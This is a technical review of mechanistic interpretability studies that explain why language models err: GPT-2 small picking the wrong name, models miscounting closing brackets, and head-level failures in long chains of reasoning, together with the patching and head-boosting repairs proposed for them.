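For the name task, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight when they used ACDC to extract a circuit. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the main test's error rate, the new circuit would match about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Using equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly answered prompts had a similar effect, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

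### Two changes that produce the wrong name

Changing the weights couldn't reveal what the manual circuit was missing, so Zhang and colleagues added heads back to it using rules. Each rule restored one head at one kind of position, such as the correct name or the last word. They searched 3,574 possible rules, using gradients to make a shortlist and then testing it exactly, with a penalty for making right answers wrong. They added 63 rules in the final version. The model got 225 of 26,000 further prompts wrong, and the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, up from 14.2%. The researchers traced how the 137 additional errors arise.

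The error can start with the object in the sentence. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small assigns "Courtney" a higher probability than "Sara". According to Zhang and colleagues, the restored heads carry information about the bone, which changes how the S-inhibition heads read the second "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads then write a different signal into the name movers' queries. The name movers copy whatever they attend to, as they do when the model is right, but this signal makes them attend more to "Courtney".

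To test the last part of this route, the researchers patched the changed part of the S-inhibition heads' output into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, leaving the keys and values unchanged. The circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts, so the altered queries are usually enough to cause the error.

That test doesn't show where the alteration comes from. To find out, the researchers ran matching prompts with "snack" in place of the object and used them to replace what the restored heads had copied from the object's position. The extended circuit still received the original prompt, and its attention weights at those heads stayed the same. This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition outputs at their earlier values, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so about half of the 137 errors depend on the object's effect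 on S-inhibition. In the other 39 corrected cases, information about the object can still change the answer by another route.

The other change affects the correct name. The extension restores five first-layer heads at that name's position. Their output passes through later MLP layers and alters the keys that the name movers use there. In one example, the model should answer "Katie" but ranks "Vanessa" higher. The altered key makes a name mover attend less to "Katie" and a negative name mover attend more to it, and both lower the margin. Patching only the keys at the correct name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Patching the keys at either mention of the subject, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none.

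*Interpretability in the Wild* had left these keys out of its search on the grounds that the correct name comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. Two of the five first-layer heads were already in the circuit as duplicate-token heads, but only at the subject's second mention. Ablating them at another position was enough to hide their part in these errors.

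The keys could help explain why some recipients are harder than others, since a name's key depends partly on which name it is. Katie was also the hardest recipient for Lisa in the forum post, but one example is not enough to establish a connection. The two changes also overlap. The 120 and 35 errors add up to more than 137, so for at least 18 errors, either change alone is enough to produce the wrong name.

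### How much the extended circuit explains

Restoring any part of a network might bring its errors back, so Zhang and colleagues also built random extensions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. A typical random extension would therefore achieve about a quarter of the extended circuit's improvement. The rest depends on which heads the researchers restored and where.

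Another rival explanation is that the extension just favours the subject's name. To test this, the researchers added a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, chosen to give the same correct agreement as the extension. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. It is a serious control because the same kind of adjustment had done at least as well as changing the replacement values used in ablation. The extension does better because it picks out which prompts fail, beyond making the wrong name more likely overall. The extension also helped under resample ablation, raising error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%.

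However, the extension is large. It adds 63 head-position pairs to the 26 in the published circuit. Zhang and colleagues explain what a few of the added pairs do, and they include the rest because the search found them useful, without identifying their roles. Even with these additions, the circuit fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors. The 137 traced errors are the ones it newly reproduces, so the 120 that follow from altered queries are 53% of all the errors in that test.

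Correct agreement also fell by 0.41 percentage points, which amounts to 106 right answers lost, compared with 137 errors corrected. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, it fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set.

The biggest gap is that nobody knows which feature of the object matters. Swapping in "snack" shows that information from the object's position contributes to the errors, but Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't identify the feature responsible. It could be the object's meaning, or how often the word appears near people's names in the training text. Without knowing this, a user can't tell in advance whether "gave a bone to" will fail for a particular pair of names. The account therefore predicts few new errors, although it explains many errors after they occur.

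### Kisses, necklaces and keys

Earlier work had also found that the object affects this task. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for prompts on which the published circuit's output differed most from the full model's. It combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations, giving a million pairs. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the paper suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit.

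Their ten worst cases only partly support that idea, because four of them involve a basketball. GPT-2 small gave the right name in all ten, while the circuit's top answer was usually "them". These cases are evidence that the circuit omits something that responds to objects, but they don't show that the missing part causes errors.

A more recent study, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), found a much larger effect of the object, though it measured something different. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts covering eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 7.5% of the others. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were more active on failed prompts. The strongest was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and its automatic label was "cryptographic keys", which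 suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of "keys".

The experiments did not support that explanation. Removing the feature from the residual stream at layer 8 should have raised accuracy on the prompts about keys, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then repeated the analysis with five random seeds, which changed the prompts. The failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but this feature ranked first in only one of the five runs. The feature appears to respond to the word "keys" in the prompt, and there is no sign that it causes the failures. Removing one feature at one layer can't rule out a cause that lies earlier in the network or involves several features.

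Moghadasi and Ghaderi's overall accuracy was 79.7% rather than about 99% because they counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model produced was the right name, whereas the other studies compared the two names. A simpler explanation for the errors after "the keys to" is therefore that the model may have been continuing a common phrase, such as "the keys to the house" or "the keys to the car", without confusing the two people. In the ten cases from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, "the" was often the model's second choice after the right name. Checking which words the model produced after "the keys to", and comparing the logits of the two names, would show whether it confused them.

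### A suppressing head that had not yet formed

The errors described so far come from a fully trained model, which usually suppresses the subject's name successfully. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a stage of training when this suppression hardly works, using saved versions of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three ranked the repeated name above the correct one on most prompts. At step 2,000, the smallest model ranked the correct name higher only 31.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing, although it was steadily getting better at predicting ordinary text.

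Dahiya and Blondin propose that the models make this error because they learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated one. They selected a set of heads that seemed to favour the wrong name, then replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. On new prompts, this raised the smallest model's margin by 0.80. Changing only the name that these heads read at the subject's first mention shifted their support towards the new name, which is good evidence that the heads copy the name they read there.

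At step 2,000, the head that would later do most to suppress the repeated name was almost inactive. It directed less than 1% of its attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's second mention, compared with 93% in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model.

To test whether the early head's output was right but too weak, Dahiya and Blondin multiplied it by 16. Accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%, which makes sense because amplifying the output can't add information from positions the head didn't attend to. They then copied only the trained head's parameters into the early model, and accuracy rose to 68.7%, while the average margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85.

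This transplant closed 35% of the gap in margin between the early and fully trained versions of the smallest model. It closed 68% of the gap for the 410-million-parameter model and 41% for the largest. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%, so the gain depends on which heads are transplanted. In the 410-million-parameter model, also transplanting eight trained heads that promote the right name brought the total to 88%.

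Components other than this head must also have improved during training, because replacing its output with an average in the fully trained models left accuracy at 78% or higher, far above the early low point. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. They found the same order in two separately trained GPT-2 models, although different heads did the suppressing in each.

These early failures have a different cause from the one Zhang and colleagues traced. The young Pythia models lacked a working suppressing head, so supplying one repaired many of their answers. When GPT-2 small names Courtney instead of Sara, its S-inhibition heads are working, but the information they receive leads them to steer the name movers towards the wrong person.

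## Miscounted closing brackets

A line of Python that starts with "print(str(str(454" needs three closing brackets. Many language models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so they choose the number in a single step. Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested this choice in seven models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt had a comment such as "#print the string 454", followed by an unfinished line like the one above. Only the three-digit number and the depth of nesting varied. The models gave the right token on these shares of the prompts:

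| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, did worst with three brackets, so size alone doesn't explain the errors. The prompts at each depth are also nearly identical, so a score of 0% is close to a single error repeated 150 times.

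Much larger models can also miscount brackets. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, whether strings of brackets were balanced. The model judged every string of up to 10 characters correctly but said an unbalanced string of 11 was balanced. Judging whether a string is balanced is a different task from writing its closing brackets, and Sato's test can't show whether the errors have the same cause.

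### Which components favour the right token

Rai and colleagues propose that some of the models' components ("sound mechanisms") reliably favour the right number of brackets, but that less reliable components ("faulty mechanisms") outweigh them.

To tell them apart, the researchers used direct logit attribution at the last token of the prompt. A head or neuron got a prompt right if it raised the logit of the correct bracket token at least as much as each of the other three. It worked on a sub-task (one of the four depths) if it got at least 70% of the 350 training prompts right. To count as sound, it had to work on more than one sub-task, because a head that favours four brackets on every prompt would score 100% on one sub-task without counting anything.

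Few components met this criterion. Of the 5,520 attention heads in the seven models, 145 worked on exactly one sub-task and 24 on more than one. Only two heads worked on more than two, one in GPT-2 XL and one in CodeLlama. Among roughly 550,000 neurons, 17 worked on two sub-tasks and none on more. The search skipped neurons with no bracket token among their 50 highest-ranked or 50 lowest-ranked tokens.

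In CodeLlama, L30H0 (layer 30, head 0) ranked the right token above three others on almost 100% of prompts at every depth, while the whole model's accuracy averaged 96%. The comparison slightly favours the head, because the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary. Even so, it is good evidence that the right answer is available inside CodeLlama on many prompts it gets wrong.

L30H0 attends mainly to the name of the first open function, which is "print" in these prompts. That token comes before the brackets, so its residual stream can't contain the number of brackets that follow. The count must affect the head's output through how strongly the head attends to "print", or through the other tokens it attends to. Rai and colleagues identify the head as reliable but don't trace how the count affects its output.

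In Llama-2-7B, the same head worked only for two and three brackets. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained further on code, so the extra training may have extended an existing mechanism to more depths.

### Why one neuron raises two answers

A neuron's output can vary in fewer ways than a head's, because only the coefficient on the neuron's fixed vector changes with the input. A positive coefficient raises the tokens at the top of the neuron's ranking, and a negative one raises those at the bottom.

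CodeLlama's neuron L19N11 has the one-bracket token among its bottom 10 tokens and the three- and four-bracket tokens among its top 50. Its average coefficient was −1.04 on prompts that needed one bracket and +1.29 on prompts that needed four, so it promoted the correct token in both cases. But when it promotes the four-bracket token, it also promotes the three-bracket token, which Rai and colleagues call noisy promotion.

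Suppose the neuron's fixed vector adds −0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 to the tokens for one, two, three and four brackets (the figures are invented). The two coefficients then give these contributions:

| Coefficient | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.29 | −0.65 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| −1.04 | 0.52 | −0.10 | −0.62 | −0.83 |

With the positive coefficient, the neuron adds 1.03 to the right answer on a four-bracket prompt but increases that answer's lead over three brackets by only 0.26. Changing the coefficient's size leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and changing its sign reverses that order, so no coefficient puts two or three brackets first. A single neuron can therefore work on at most two of the four sub-tasks.

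To see how common noisy promotion is, the researchers counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token a logit at least half as large as the highest it gave any token. They then measured recall, which is how often a component promotes a token when that token is right, and precision, which is how rarely it promotes the token when another is right. Most components scored low on both. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. The model's answer therefore depends on the sum of many contributions that each support several answers.

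### How a reliable head is outvoted

These contributions add up like votes of different sizes. In this invented example, the prompt needs four brackets, and three unreliable components outweigh one reliable head:

| Component | Added to four brackets | Added to three brackets | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Unreliable component A | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Unreliable component B | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
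| Unreliable component C | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.9 | −0.4 |

The model writes three brackets, although its reliable head clearly favours four. All three unreliable components also promote the right token, but they promote the wrong one more. If a researcher multiplies the reliable head's output by α, the margin becomes:

margin = 2.0α − 2.4

Any α above 1.2 corrects the answer, provided the other components don't change in response.

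### Boosting the reliable components

Rai and colleagues turned this idea into a repair called RASteer. It ranks components by the number of sub-tasks they work on, and then by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It multiplies the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on separate prompts. RASteer boosts the same heads at every token position and on every sub-task, so it can be applied without knowing the right number of brackets in advance.

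Boosting ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on three-bracket and four-bracket prompts. With up to 60 heads boosted, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four-bracket prompts. Boosting neurons helped much less. In GPT-2 XL, boosting five heads was enough to fix the three-bracket prompts, while boosting 60 neurons had no effect.

The boost is unlikely to work simply by biasing the model towards longer bracket tokens, because it corrected the three- and four-bracket answers and left the one- and two-bracket answers almost perfect. Such a bias could do this only if it were large enough to correct the four-bracket prompts but too small to spoil the others.

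The researchers also used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to check whether boosting heads harmed general coding. With 20 heads boosted, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, a loss of one problem, and Pythia's rose by one problem. Llama 2 improved from 11.58% to 17.07%, or nine problems. Boosting up to 60 heads lowered the CodeLlama and Pythia scores by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The repair seems to do little harm at 20 heads, but these scores don't show whether it prevents bracket errors in realistic code. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may exaggerate its benefits.

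The gains were smaller in arithmetic, where the researchers boosted 30 heads ranked by recall. Pythia's accuracy rose from 14.41% to 34.66% on multiplication and from 25.41% to 31.66% on addition. Llama-3-8B gained 6 percentage points on multiplication and at most 2 on the other three operations. GPT-2 XL improved only on division, by 4 points. Boosting useful heads can help with arithmetic, but most of Pythia's answers were still wrong, so those errors need another explanation.

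### Other explanations for the repair

Direct contributions show which answer each component supports, but not why. L19N11 raises the three-bracket token on four-bracket prompts because its coefficient is positive there. Explaining the coefficient would require tracing which earlier components set it and what information from the prompt they use. Rai and colleagues did not investigate this because they deliberately limited their study to components that write directly to the answer.

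The successful boost doesn't show what caused the error either. In the invented example, the reliable head might normally add 3.0 to the margin but only 2.0 on the failed prompt. Boosting the head would then fix an error caused by its own weakness, while the unreliable components behaved as usual.

Removing the faulty components would test the proposed interference more directly, as researchers have done with harmful heads in long chains of reasoning. A control with randomly chosen heads would also help. Guo and colleagues corrected 38.4% of new errors in Pythia-160M by removing heads that promoted outdated values, compared with 8.7% by removing random heads from the same layers. Rai and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of their repair depends on choosing reliable heads.

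"Failure by Interference" concludes that models fail because faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones, not because sound ones are missing. CodeLlama fits this conclusion well, but the smaller models don't. In GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, no component that works with four brackets also works at another depth, so neither model has a sound mechanism for four brackets by the paper's definition. Boosting ten heads still brought GPT-2 Medium to about 100% accuracy, and eight of them worked on only one sub-task. The boost may be combining the narrow effects of several heads to produce the right answer, rather than uncovering a mechanism that could already produce it.

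The account also doesn't predict where the repair will fail. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have one head that works with four brackets, and their 60 highest-ranked heads have similar F1 scores. Yet the repair worked in GPT-2 Medium but not in GPT-2 Small. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to "an unexplored factor".

In a comparison with heads chosen by activation patching, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought Pythia's accuracy to about 100%. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five heads from the patching results to the ten already being boosted reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%. The added heads worked at earlier token positions and couldn't write directly to the answer, so they must have changed what later components did, an effect that a simple sum of votes leaves out.

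### Errors from heads that are too weak

On some other tasks, there is direct evidence that useful heads are weaker when the model fails. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies why a model can answer a question in one wording and fail in another. It tests 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

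Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose output describes the task, which they call lexical task heads. For "The capital city of Japan is", the logit lens shows words like "cities" in the output of some heads. They propose that these heads help later retrieval heads pick the right fact about Japan, "Tokyo". On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a list of examples.

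Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and less strongly. To test whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs on failed prompts with scaled-up averages of their outputs on successful ones. This corrected some errors. It also led more retrieval heads to favour the right answer, which supports the proposed sequence from task to fact. The averages were taken over many prompts, so they supplied general information about the task rather than the answer to a particular question.

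Interference between tasks can also occur here. Given the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model should complete "Bluesmobile" with its manufacturer, Dodge, but it answers "America". The Hwasong-6 example is ambiguous because North Korea could be either the missile's producer or its country. Such examples weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one, so a weak correct signal and a strong competing signal can have the same cause.

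Yang and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a successful boost alone would be, because they also compared the heads on successful and failed prompts. But their repair fixed only some of the errors, and supplying the heads' outputs to prompts that didn't state the task recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. They didn't study brackets, so their results make weak heads a plausible rival explanation for the bracket errors but don't confirm it.

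### A bracket counter with predictable errors

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a fuller explanation of a bracket error, using a small model built for interpretability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which left far fewer connections to trace. One model had to close a list with "]" if it was flat or "]]" if it contained another list.

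The researchers found that the model decides in three steps:

1. It marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head in layer 2 attends about equally to all the tokens so far, so it writes the average of these marks. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold and promotes "]]" if it is high enough.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes "]]". If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only "]". Stray brackets cause the opposite error. A flat list has one opening bracket, but if a comment before it contains two more, there are three in 15 tokens. The average is again 0.2, and the model wrongly writes "]]".

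Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them. The first head writes a misleading depth because it measures how common opening brackets are, which usually but not always indicates how many remain open. This account explains why the component gives the wrong signal and identifies new inputs that will make it fail, neither of which RASteer's scores can do.

Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability, so it isn't peculiar to sparse models. The dense models may not use the same circuit, though, and list length can't explain the errors on Rai and colleagues' short prompts. Averaging could still make deep nesting harder in those prompts. If a prompt has 10 other tokens and each level of nesting adds two, one of them a bracket, the average rises by 0.06 between one and two brackets but by only 0.035 between three and four. A model that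 relied on this average would distinguish three brackets from four less reliably than one from two. Researchers could test this by adding irrelevant text before the unfinished line and checking whether the models start writing too few brackets.

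## Errors in long chains of reasoning

A model chooses its closing brackets in a single token, so researchers know where to look for the error. But when a model works through a problem step by step, it may write hundreds of tokens, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li et al., 2026) investigates why such mistakes become more common as problems get longer.

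They used seven tasks that they could lengthen without requiring new skills. In one, a coin starts heads up, and the model reads a list of 10 to 50 actions, such as "Matthew doesn't flip. Then Daniel flips", then works out which side ends facing up. The others were multiplication, adding and subtracting a series of numbers, joining the last letters of words, counting objects, and working out by hand what two short Python programs would return. Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to set out each step, which made the errors easier to locate and classify.

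The main experiments covered three models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini) and one from 2025, Qwen3-8B, with its longer "thinking" mode turned off. With 50 coin actions, Qwen2.5 gave the right answer 46.2% of the time, Phi-3 51.2%, Llama-3 71.0% and Qwen3 98.8%. Qwen3's score shows that models of this size can do the task.

### Finding the first wrong token

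The probability of a fully correct solution is a product:

P(all correct) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(answer, given all steps)

After the first mistake the model is working from false information, so later mistakes may only be consequences of the first. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the first wrong token in each solution. They sorted the coin-task errors into eight types, such as recalling the wrong name, recalling the wrong action or updating the coin incorrectly. Wrong names accounted for 78.6% of Qwen2.5's errors on problems with 50 actions. The name doesn't affect the coin, but a model that writes the wrong one may then apply that person's action.

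One or two error types also dominated most of the other tasks. When Qwen2.5 multiplied a three-digit number by a six-digit one, 96.3% of its errors came from picking the wrong digit or shifting a partial product by the wrong number of places. The main error varies between models, though. On the coin task, 72.4% of Llama-3's errors came from miscopying the coin's final state into the answer, which an explanation of wrong names would not cover.

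Accuracy would fall with length even if each step stayed equally easy. A model that gets 98.5% of steps right would solve 86% of 10-step problems but only 47% of 50-step problems. Li and colleagues counted errors per problem, so their figures don't separate this accumulation of errors from a rising error rate per step.

The main error types became more common as problems got longer, while the others together changed little. If the error rate per step were constant, every type that can occur at any step should become more common, so this is some evidence that recalling names gets harder. But some of the other types, such as misstating the coin's starting side, can occur only once per problem and wouldn't become more common with length anyway.

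### Heads that write both answers

Li and colleagues propose that the model has signals for both the right and wrong tokens, and that it errs when the wrong signal is stronger, as with the brackets. In their account, processing heads in the early and middle layers build these signals, and answer-writing heads in later layers pass them on. Their most detailed evidence comes from comparing ten right and ten wrong predictions in Qwen2.5's recall of names.

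To find answer-writing heads, they applied the logit lens just after each layer's attention step, with and without one head's output. If p is the lens probability of the token that the model finally writes, then:

score = (p with the head − p without it) / p with the head

For example, a head scores 0.8 if removing it cuts p from 0.001 to 0.0002. Lens probabilities stay tiny until the last few layers, so when the drop in p was not divided by the original p, almost all the highest-scoring heads were in the last two or three layers.

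A few of the model's 784 heads scored around 0.8. When the researchers replaced the predicted token with random ones, no head averaged much above 0.06. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same for right and wrong predictions, whereas two random sets of ten would usually share none. On the failed predictions, the wrong name had an average rank of 2.47 in the outputs of two answer-writing heads, and the right name 4.33. These heads therefore seem to carry both names, which suggests the error starts earlier.

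The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues favoured this score partly because it gives similar results on right and wrong predictions. They also acknowledge that the logit lens can give inaccurate readings of intermediate layers.

### Removing one head at a time

Li and colleagues looked for processing heads by zero-ablating each head at every token position and measuring how the probability of the original prediction changed. Zeroing certain heads in layers 0 and 3 (counting from 0), which the researchers call basic heads, reduced that probability to almost zero, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The other influential heads formed two almost separate groups, one supporting right predictions and the other, which they call erroneous processing heads, supporting wrong ones.

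Removing any one of four erroneous processing heads raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6 on the ten failed predictions. Because ten cases is a small sample, the researchers also drew 100 wrong and 300 right predictions from each of the coin and multiplication tasks. Removing a single head again corrected many of the wrong predictions and mostly preserved the right ones. After the coin errors were corrected, 93.3% of the top 15 heads supporting the answer matched those for predictions that were right from the start.

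These results show that individual heads can determine the answer, but "erroneous processing" may be a misleading name for what they do. Three of the four heads are in layer 0, where they read token vectors that no other component has processed, so they can't respond to anything the model has worked out internally. If they do harm on only some problems, the cause must be which tokens they read or how later layers use their output.

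A head's category also depends on the task. Head 11 in layer 3 is a basic head on the coin task, where removing it destroys right and wrong predictions alike. In multiplication, the researchers removed the same head to correct wrong digits.

### Correcting errors as the model writes

Li and colleagues built a repair that chooses which head to remove while the model is writing. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability:

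1. If the entropy of the next token exceeds 0.3, the repair starts.
2. A separate model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on earlier errors, picks three heads from a short list (eight heads for Qwen2.5).
3. The main model predicts the token three times, each time without one of those heads, and the majority decides.

In a second version, the researchers supplied the exact locations of the errors instead of relying on entropy. The table gives Qwen2.5's accuracy on about 100 problems per task, averaged over three runs:

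| Task | Original | Head removal | Head removal with error locations supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, 50 actions | 48.3% | 60.4% | 81.2% |
| Multiplication, 3 × 6 digits | 43.0% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Last letters, 6 words | 11.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| Python: folder depth, 30 operations | 56.8% | 66.6% | 71.3% |
| Addition and subtraction, 50 numbers | 39.2% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Counting objects, 30 items | 52.0% | 56.0% | 76.0% |
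| Python: students doing homework, 10 students | 41.1% | 46.0% | 54.5% |
| Average | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |

The average gain was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5, 6.4 for Llama-3, 4.9 for Phi-3 and 1.6 for Qwen3, which had less room to improve. The repair also helped on counting objects and on the homework program, although the head-selecting model had not been trained on either. On Big-GSM, a set of long mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5 improved only from 52.7% to 54.4%.

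The second version isn't usable in practice, because someone must already know the correct solution, but it shows how much a better detector could help. Qwen2.5's wrong predictions on the coin task had an average entropy of 0.097, so at most a third of them could have exceeded the 0.3 threshold. The detector must therefore have missed most of these errors. Even with every location supplied, the model got 38.7% of the problems wrong.

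Two controls suggest that the choice of head matters. Forbidding the model's first choice and sampling another token helped slightly on the coin task but substantially hurt performance on multiplication and the folder program. Picking heads at random from the short list also did worse than using the trained selector. But the heads are partly interchangeable. On held-out errors from familiar tasks, a head picked at random from the list corrected Qwen2.5's prediction 42.3% of the time, compared with 79.6% for one chosen by the selector.

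### Repairing the cause or tipping the choice

The wrong predictions had an average entropy of 0.097, which corresponds to a split of roughly 98% to 2% if only two tokens are plausible. Some may have been close calls, but the model must have assigned high probability to many of its wrong answers. This counts against the possibility that the model was almost undecided between two names, in which case removing nearly any influential head might have changed the answer.

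The right predictions were even more confident, with an average entropy of 0.000 to three decimal places. They would be hard to change whatever the removed head did, so the fact that they stayed the same without it is weak evidence that the head specifically causes errors. A better test would pair right and wrong predictions with similar margins, as Zhang and colleagues did for the name task in GPT-2 small.

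The larger gap is that Li and colleagues don't show that these heads behave differently when the model fails. As with the boosted bracket heads, the repair may only compensate for a correct signal that was too weak. Comparing the heads' outputs in matched correct and incorrect runs would test this.

*ChainSearch* (2026) reports another intervention on attention heads, which had much less success. It tried to improve step-by-step reasoning by adding directions associated with correct reasoning to the outputs of selected heads. At most 5 of 256 problems improved, and changing the selected heads didn't help more reliably than changing random ones. One version that changed all 22 available heads corrected three wrong answers but made seven correct ones wrong. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who removed heads instead of adding a direction and chose them separately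 for each token. They suggest that finding heads associated with correct reasoning isn't enough to fix reasoning errors.

### Why more steps might produce more wrong names

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why errors increase with length. Longer problems contain more items to search through, and the heads that support right answers may become less reliable beyond the lengths the model saw in training. Heads that follow local patterns would then determine the answer more often. They present this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't predict which wrong name the model will write.

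Some errors in long chains of reasoning may come from how models look up paired items. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model can find Ann by her position in the list, through her link to "pie", or through a direct pointer to her name. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) separated these routes by copying the final token's residual stream between prompts in which each route led to a different answer. In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups of items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the indicated position.

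The coin task may depend on position even more, because the model must find each next action without a question that identifies it. If imprecise positions cause the errors, the wrong names should usually come from neighbouring actions and should be most common in the middle of the list. Li and colleagues don't report where the wrong names came from, but researchers could use their data to test this.

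Repeated names could also cause errors. In one 10-action example, Matthew follows "Ethan flips" the first time and Daniel follows it the second. A head that finds the next name by matching the previous step would have two candidates, and more in longer lists drawn from the same names. Giving every person a different name would remove this ambiguity without changing the number of steps. If wrong names then became much rarer, repetition would be the better explanation.

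Xu, Pan and colleagues (*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, 2026) propose that information from earlier steps gets lost. They studied open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that write long reasoning before answering. To estimate how much each step influenced later ones, they multiplied attention weights by gradients. In wrong solutions, the early layers relied mostly on the current step, and the influence of earlier steps faded faster in the later layers.

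Their repair sets a minimum share of attention for earlier text in the first few layers and carries a summary of the previous step forward in the last few. It improved accuracy on mathematics, science and coding. However, the right and wrong solutions contained different text, so an earlier mistake could have caused the weaker links. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also attributes rising error rates to fading attention, but presents its derivation as motivation for the model, not as a quantitative proof.

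Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma3-12B performed much better on a long task when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, so it read fewer of its own errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the same study found this effect in Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, regardless of size, but not in their thinking mode. The effect may explain why solutions deteriorate after a mistake, but it can't explain the first wrong token, which Li and colleagues studied.

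### Patching a reasoning chain in sequence

Li and colleagues examined one token in each chain. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for the heads that carry the benefit of reasoning across the whole chain. They gave 32 simple arithmetic word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B, once with an example worked step by step and once with an example that gave only the answer.

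For every token of the written reasoning, they took each head's output and patched it into the run without reasoning, just after "The answer is". Patching any single head made no meaningful difference. They then grouped the tokens by part of speech, selected the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all of the selected heads together. This reduced the average distance between the predicted probabilities and those after reasoning from 0.3865 to 0.2415, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69.

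Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce it. The heads therefore seem to carry some information specific to the problem and some that transfers between problems. But the target was the model's prediction after reasoning, which was wrong about a third of the time, so moving closer to the target doesn't always mean moving closer to the correct answer.

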